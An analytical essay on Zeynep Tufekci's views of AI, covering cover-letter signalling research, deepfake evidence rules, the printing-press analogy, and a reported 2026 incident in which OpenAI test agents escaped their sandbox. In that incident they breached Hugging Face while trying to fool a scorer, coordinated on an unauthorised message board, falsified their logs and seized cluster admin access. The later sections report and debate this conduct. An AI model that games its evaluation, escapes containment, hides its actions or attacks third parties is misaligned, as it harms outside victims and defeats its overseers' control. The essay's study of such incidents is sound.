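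In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score about 1.6 million of the cover letters on a scale from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the applicant had read and understood the job advertisement. Letters copied almost word for word from earlier ones got no points for tailoring.

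Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, that had fallen to $14.85. High scores had also predicted who would finish the job with a five-star rating, but they no longer did. AI writing seems to be the reason. Letters averaged 5.2 points before ChatGPT, while those written with the website's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Among the AI letters, those that applicants spent longer on tended to score lower.

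Employers had been relying on a very small proof of effort. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant took about a minute and a half to read the job ad and write a cover letter.

To find out what the loss means for workers, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. The simulation is more extreme than the real market was in 2024, when employers still gave tailored letters some weight. Even so, the market's total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. Losing a way to stand out is unfair to able workers, but it isn't the "chaos and destruction" of Tufekci's keynote abstract.

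*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tested the next step of her argument, that people who lose one kind of proof turn to another. It examined 5.8 million applications on the same website from January to September 2023. After the AI writing tool appeared that April, the link between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply fell by 52%. It fell more among employers who had recently hired on the site, perhaps because they knew the applicants better and noticed the change. The link between getting a reply and the website's reputation score, which reflects a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22%.

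That is close to Tufekci's prediction, recorded in Yin's notes, that employers will go back to hiring through personal networks and from Ivy League universities. A record of finished jobs is a fairer test than either because it concerns the work itself, but newcomers don't have one. It may also be a poor replacement for the cover letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other things employers could see about applicants explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

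Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the number of jobs workers completed, though they followed the market for only five months after the tool's launch. They also found that the same worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent longer editing the AI's draft. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. The economist Bo Cowgill told empiricrafting, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that AI can make everyone look alike, or can reveal skill more clearly if skilled people get more out of it.

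The evidence supports the first half of Tufekci's argument well, at least for small online jobs. Employers lost a useful signal and turned to something that favours established workers, but hiring carried on much as before. Employers who fill permanent posts can also interview and test people, so they may need the letter even less.

### Video in court

Convicting the wrong person does far more harm than making a bad hire. In August 2025, the television host Chris Cuomo shared a fake video of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. She responded by telling him to use his critical thinking skills. In *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*, Tufekci (2025) called that advice inadequate because the fakes keep improving. Forgers can also use critical thinking, to choose the best of many generated versions.

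Cuomo's mistake does not illustrate this well, because the video carried a prominent label saying that it came from AI, as the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception*. Tufekci's argument is stronger for private people, who have no staff to disprove a lie and no public record to check it against. She imagines a camera catching someone scratching a neighbour's car. The culprit could say the video was fake, or produce another showing somebody else doing it.

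A month later, in Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, California judge Victoria Kolakowski ended a lawsuit as a penalty because the plaintiffs had submitted several deepfakes as evidence, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). The forgeries were poor. One video looped, and a picture supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge also suspected other exhibits but said she lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to check them, as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports. Tufekci is worried about forgeries made more carefully than these.

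American courts do have some protection against the opposite trick, in which a guilty person calls a real video fake. Most federal judges in a survey described in Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* (2026) indicated that they would not accept such an objection without supporting evidence. By May 2026 the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had drafted a rule on deepfakes but not approved it, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Under the draft, anyone who called an item a deepfake would first have to offer evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than courts usually apply, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) explains. Work on the rules has since paused.

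This approach would stop people from escaping the consequences of a real video just by calling it a deepfake. It would do much less for the victim of a convincing forgery, who would have to find evidence of the forgery and might have to pay an expert to do it.

Tufekci's deeper fear is that governments might respond by installing more cameras and writing rules under which courts trust only official footage. She has a similar worry about proof of identity. In London she described a future in which people scan their irises to prove they are human, and a few companies hold billions of biometric records. No court case or draft rule has gone in this direction so far, so the last step of her argument remains a prediction. It is still sensible to prepare for it, because a government that wants more surveillance could use forged evidence as an excuse.

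She would rather use cryptography. A camera could, for example, digitally sign each video as it records. Anyone could then check that the file came from that camera and hadn't been altered since, without relying on a government to vouch for it. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets people prove a fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. These tools would help, but a signature can't show that a scene was real, because a forger can point a genuine camera at a screen. Most honest videos would also lack signatures for years.

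She admits in the column that elections are a partial exception to her argument. Deepfakes have done less damage there than many people feared. Voters who want to believe the worst of a politician will accept even a crude fake, so a more convincing one makes little difference.

### The printing press and the wars of religion

Tufekci's main evidence that such a change can be catastrophic is the history of the printing press. The Catholic Church expected the press to produce more Latin Bibles and indulgences, which it sold to believers as relief from punishment for sin. Martin Luther and other reformers used it to print pamphlets in languages that ordinary people could read, and the Church split. In the NeurIPS abstract, she ranks the wars that followed above all later major wars and pandemics combined.

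She does not say which population she means. The comparison fails for the world as a whole but is closer to holding for Europe and Germany. The percentages below are rough sums of commonly used estimates, as shares of the population at the time. They include deaths from the hunger and disease that the wars caused.

| Population | Wars of religion, 16th and 17th centuries | Later major wars and pandemics |
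|---|---|---|
| World | 2–3% | At least 7% |
| Europe | 10–15% | About 15% |
| Germany | 15–35% | 15–20% |

The world figures include deaths from the First World War, the influenza of 1918 and the Taiping civil war in 19th-century China, as well as the Second World War. A count that begins with the invention of printing should also include the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas, which by some estimates killed nearly a tenth of all people alive. The claim is doubtful for Europe. It holds for Germany if the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed a third of the population, but at the lower estimates the two sides are about equal.

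These wars also had causes other than printing. Printing helped the Reformation spread, and without it Luther might have remained a local troublemaker. But the followers of the Czech reformer Jan Hus had fought a long religious war in Bohemia before Johannes Gutenberg printed anything. The Thirty Years' War began more than 160 years after Gutenberg's press, and it was about power as well as faith. Catholic France joined Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs. Printing made a religious conflict larger and harder to suppress, and rulers then turned it into wars for their own reasons.

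The comparison therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Tufekci draws. It shows that a technology that makes communication cheap can worsen existing conflicts for generations, but not that such a technology usually leads to disaster. Her column on deepfakes contains a milder precedent. She notes that photographs stopped being definite proof long ago, and courts kept using them by asking witnesses to confirm what they showed. But courts had decades to get used to doctored photographs, while convincing fake video became cheap within a few years.

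## The 2026 rogue-agent incident and the safety and ethics camps

### Plausibility engines

After Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X in July 2025 and announced "MechaHitler mode", Tufekci wrote in a New York Times column, *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, that language models are "plausibility engines". She wrote that even one trained only on the best peer-reviewed science would make some plausible but false statements. Her account explains why language models are good at producing things that only have to look right, such as a forged video or a tailored cover letter.

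Tufekci thought companies had little power to correct this, writing that such models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed". Shortly before the episode, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Google had told Gemini not to draw mostly white men, and it drew Black Nazis and female popes.

In a column of June 30, 2026, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026), she applied the idea to jobs. She wrote that language models cannot test whether their answers are correct and that "they'll never be able to on their own". Her main example was Meta, which had an AI system handle requests from people locked out of their accounts. Scammers talked it into handing over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. In *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*, Simanaitis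 quotes another example from the original column, an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly promised a refund to a customer, who sued and won. Tufekci expects AI to keep failing like this in most jobs, whatever new models come out, except in work such as coding, where results can be checked automatically.

Some of the most impressive results of 2026 fall within that exception. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker, an ordinary program that tests every logical step, rejected arguments that were plausible but wrong. Running code gives programmers a similar check, although a test catches only the mistakes it covers.

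But her description of training, which mentions people giving answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the instructions in system prompts, leaves out an important method. Companies also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward correct answers, as DeepSeek did with the model she wrote about in 2025. Such a model still chooses its words by probability, but this training makes correct answers more probable, and the model often catches its own mistakes while working through a problem. "Never" is therefore too strong, even if no model catches all its mistakes.

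Forecasting is harder to fit into her account, because nobody can check a forecast when it is made. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Tufekci could reply that a forecaster has to say what is probable, which she thinks these models can do. But then a plausibility engine can do much of what she reserves for people with common sense and reasoning.

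Her argument is stronger when it concerns rare failures. An assistant that handles 99 account requests correctly may still be unacceptable if it gives the hundredth account to a thief. Companies are trying to prevent such failures by surrounding models with conventional software that limits what they can do and checks their results. Tufekci concedes that this could, in theory, make most jobs more like coding. That is a large concession, because employers will buy the model and the checks together. Her description of the model alone therefore can't settle how many jobs AI can do, since that also depends on how good the checks become.

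### The attack on Hugging Face

An automatic check is also of little use if the system being checked can tamper with it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI spent days trying to tamper with one and ended up attacking another company.

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step direction, could hack. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Tuquero (2026) explains in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards around hacking for the test and intended to keep them off the internet. Some agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stole data, and Hugging Face took days to detect them. It reported the attack to the FBI. OpenAI took even longer to realise that its agents were responsible.

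Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one.

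According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by accident, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right codes anyway. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes and disqualify any agent that had cheated.

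OpenAI had never built that check. The agents attacked a company because of a plausible but false assumption, when they could have passed with the codes they already had. This closely fits Tufekci's description of language models. But the incident is much less reassuring than her column on jobs, because the mistake did not stop hundreds of agents from dividing up the work and achieving things that none could have achieved alone. Hacking also falls within her exception, since an intruder soon finds out whether a break-in has worked, so by her own account AI should be good at it.

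The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, in three to six cases an agent briefly considered alerting a human to cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none did. The investigators had to use AI models to get through the transcripts and could not rule out that those models had misled them, so the figures are estimates, though the attack itself is beyond dispute.

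### Loss of control or negligence?

Many in the safety camp saw the attack as an early case of what they had warned about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant how far AI had already progressed towards a takeover, not the probability of one. She fears that a somewhat more ambitious and deceptive group of agents would try to keep a hidden copy of itself running inside an AI company, and could then recruit newer models as the company built them. In August 2026 she expected agents to be capable of keeping such a copy running within about six months.

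One later event makes her scenario easier to imagine. Platformer, citing OpenAI's account, reports that between July 13 and 19 OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. METR's investigation didn't cover this event, so much less is known about it. Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and activity on the message board fell sharply once many of their runs had ended. A takeover would require goals that outlast the task, and the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that agents will develop them.

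Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, works at the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look extremely powerful. The computer scientist Alan Woodward also rejected the more dramatic headlines, telling Scientific American that the incident was not a case of "really running amok."

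The evidence of negligence is strong. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, pointed to an agent that had called the attack "arguably unauthorized". He told Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that OpenAI should have had a system that looked for such statements. Marcus doesn't fit neatly into the safety or the ethics camp. He found the agents' behaviour alarming and OpenAI's oversight worse, but insisted that the systems are "not actually that smart". He wants binding industry standards, and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

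But negligence explains only why nobody stopped the agents, not why so many of them attacked. OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Tuquero notes that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested in a recent hacking study tried to cheat at least some of the time. Probably, current training methods produce systems that will break rules to finish a task, and carelessness determines how much damage they do. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that carelessness at every company explains the attacks.

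Khlaaf's objection to the word "intent" matters less than it seems to, because an agent can break into a company without wanting anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about loss of control for years, compared the agents to a chess program that beats him: "it's just a program pursuing its objectives". Calling an agent autonomous also doesn't excuse whoever switched it on, just as owners are still responsible for dogs that act on their own.

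The two camps disagree most about what happens next. If Khlaaf is right, companies can prevent such attacks with existing engineering practices. Cotra expects agents to get better at defeating those practices, and the agents in the incident had already begun working on ways to falsify their own records. Good engineering would have prevented the July incident. It is unclear whether it will be enough for much stronger agents, but a company that neglects the basics now is badly prepared either way.

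Tufekci does not appear to have commented publicly on the attack, but her published views are relevant to both readings of it. The safety camp would accept almost all of her claim that companies can't fully control their models and don't entirely understand them. In her July 2025 column, she cited one of that camp's best-known findings, from an early 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. After they gave an OpenAI model a little extra training in writing insecure computer code, it began to praise Hitler and vow to enslave humanity, which were unrelated to the training.

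The same premises strengthen Khlaaf's case against OpenAI. In the June 2026 column, Tufekci described how users had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic replied that no guardrail is insurmountable, and she answered, "Which is exactly the point." A company that knows its instructions may fail has less excuse for relying on them. In her DeepSeek column of February 2025, Tufekci had accused others of fantasising about a "future rogue AI". That remark looks mistaken now that, seventeen months later, agents have attacked a real company against their operator's wishes, though the attack supports her advice in the same column to strengthen computer networks.

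### Between the two camps

Tufekci shares the ethics camp's focus on companies and governments, and her phrase "plausibility engine" resembles that camp's famous term for language models, "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues used the term in 2021 to mean that the models string words together by probability without understanding them. But Tufekci and Bender draw very different conclusions about how much such systems matter.

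The cover text of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* answers "no" to whether AI will take over the world and "LOL" to whether it will replace everyone's jobs. It calls these fears symptoms of the hype that technology companies use. Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a marketing term and now covers everything from chess programs to machine translation. Tufekci also dismisses the prediction that AI is about to take everyone's job. But although she thinks language models only produce plausible text, she wrote in the June column that they do many things "with astounding proficiency", and that AI may transform society even more than electricity did.

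She is closer to the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, one of the three authors who answered the extinction statement in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as something like a separate species. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Tufekci also rejects both doom and optimism, and prefers to compare AI with earlier inventions. All three would rather make society resilient than try to keep AI in a few hands.

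Tufekci and Narayanan and Kapoor differ mainly about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic changes to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Tufekci worries about changes that can happen without an organisation deciding to make them. An employer can take years to adopt AI and still find that its applicants' cover letters became useless within months. The "normal technology" view describes adoption by institutions well, but it is less suited to harms that reach institutions from outside.

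Tufekci's keynote at NeurIPS in December 2025 was about good-enough AI. The Atlantic contrasted it with the warnings of Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI who had signed the extinction statement. Bengio, like others in the safety camp, worries about systems that act against people's wishes.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit neatly on either side of that contrast. The agents made elementary mistakes and were far from superintelligent. Much of their power came from numbers and persistence, because OpenAI could launch them by the tens of thousands. They were dangerous for the reasons Tufekci worries about good-enough AI, but they did what the safety camp fears. Her concept of good-enough AI applies to loss of control at least as well as to cover letters, though she has not used it that way.

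### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Tufekci often presents attention as something people can waste. She ended the June column by urging readers to "stop freaking out about the wrong things", by which she mainly meant mass unemployment. The ethics camp has long said the same about fears of extinction, and Khlaaf said it about fears of rogue agents. If these critics are right, even sincere warnings about catastrophe do harm, because they draw concern away from people whom AI is hurting now.

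Dan Hendrycks, one of the organisers of the 2023 statement, said when it came out that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. His answer is about what people should do, so it doesn't show how they actually respond to reading about the end of the world.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were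 much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that one fear pushes out another. But people can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can pass two laws. Survey participants also spent only moments reading the headlines, whereas the public has now heard about extinction for years. The experiment can't show whether ministers, journalists or research funders neglect present harms because they are busy with future ones.

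The response to the Hugging Face attack offers a little evidence about how officials react to such incidents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and he and 14 others told the company to preserve its records, according to Tuquero. Khlaaf considered the story a distraction, but it was followed by the kind of scrutiny of a company that she wants. But prosecutors may have acted because the attack had an identifiable victim. Most of the harms Tufekci writes about have none, and no company has to call the FBI when, for example, an employer quietly passes over a likely union organiser.

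The demands on legislators compete more directly. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 technology employees, including the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced models. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, took the METR findings as a reason to listen to them. A slowdown might give society more time to adapt to AI, but it would do nothing about models that people can already download or chatbots that sell their users things. Liability of the kind Marcus proposes would help with both kinds of danger, because a company that must pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent it, whether a rogue agent or a careless business decision causes it.
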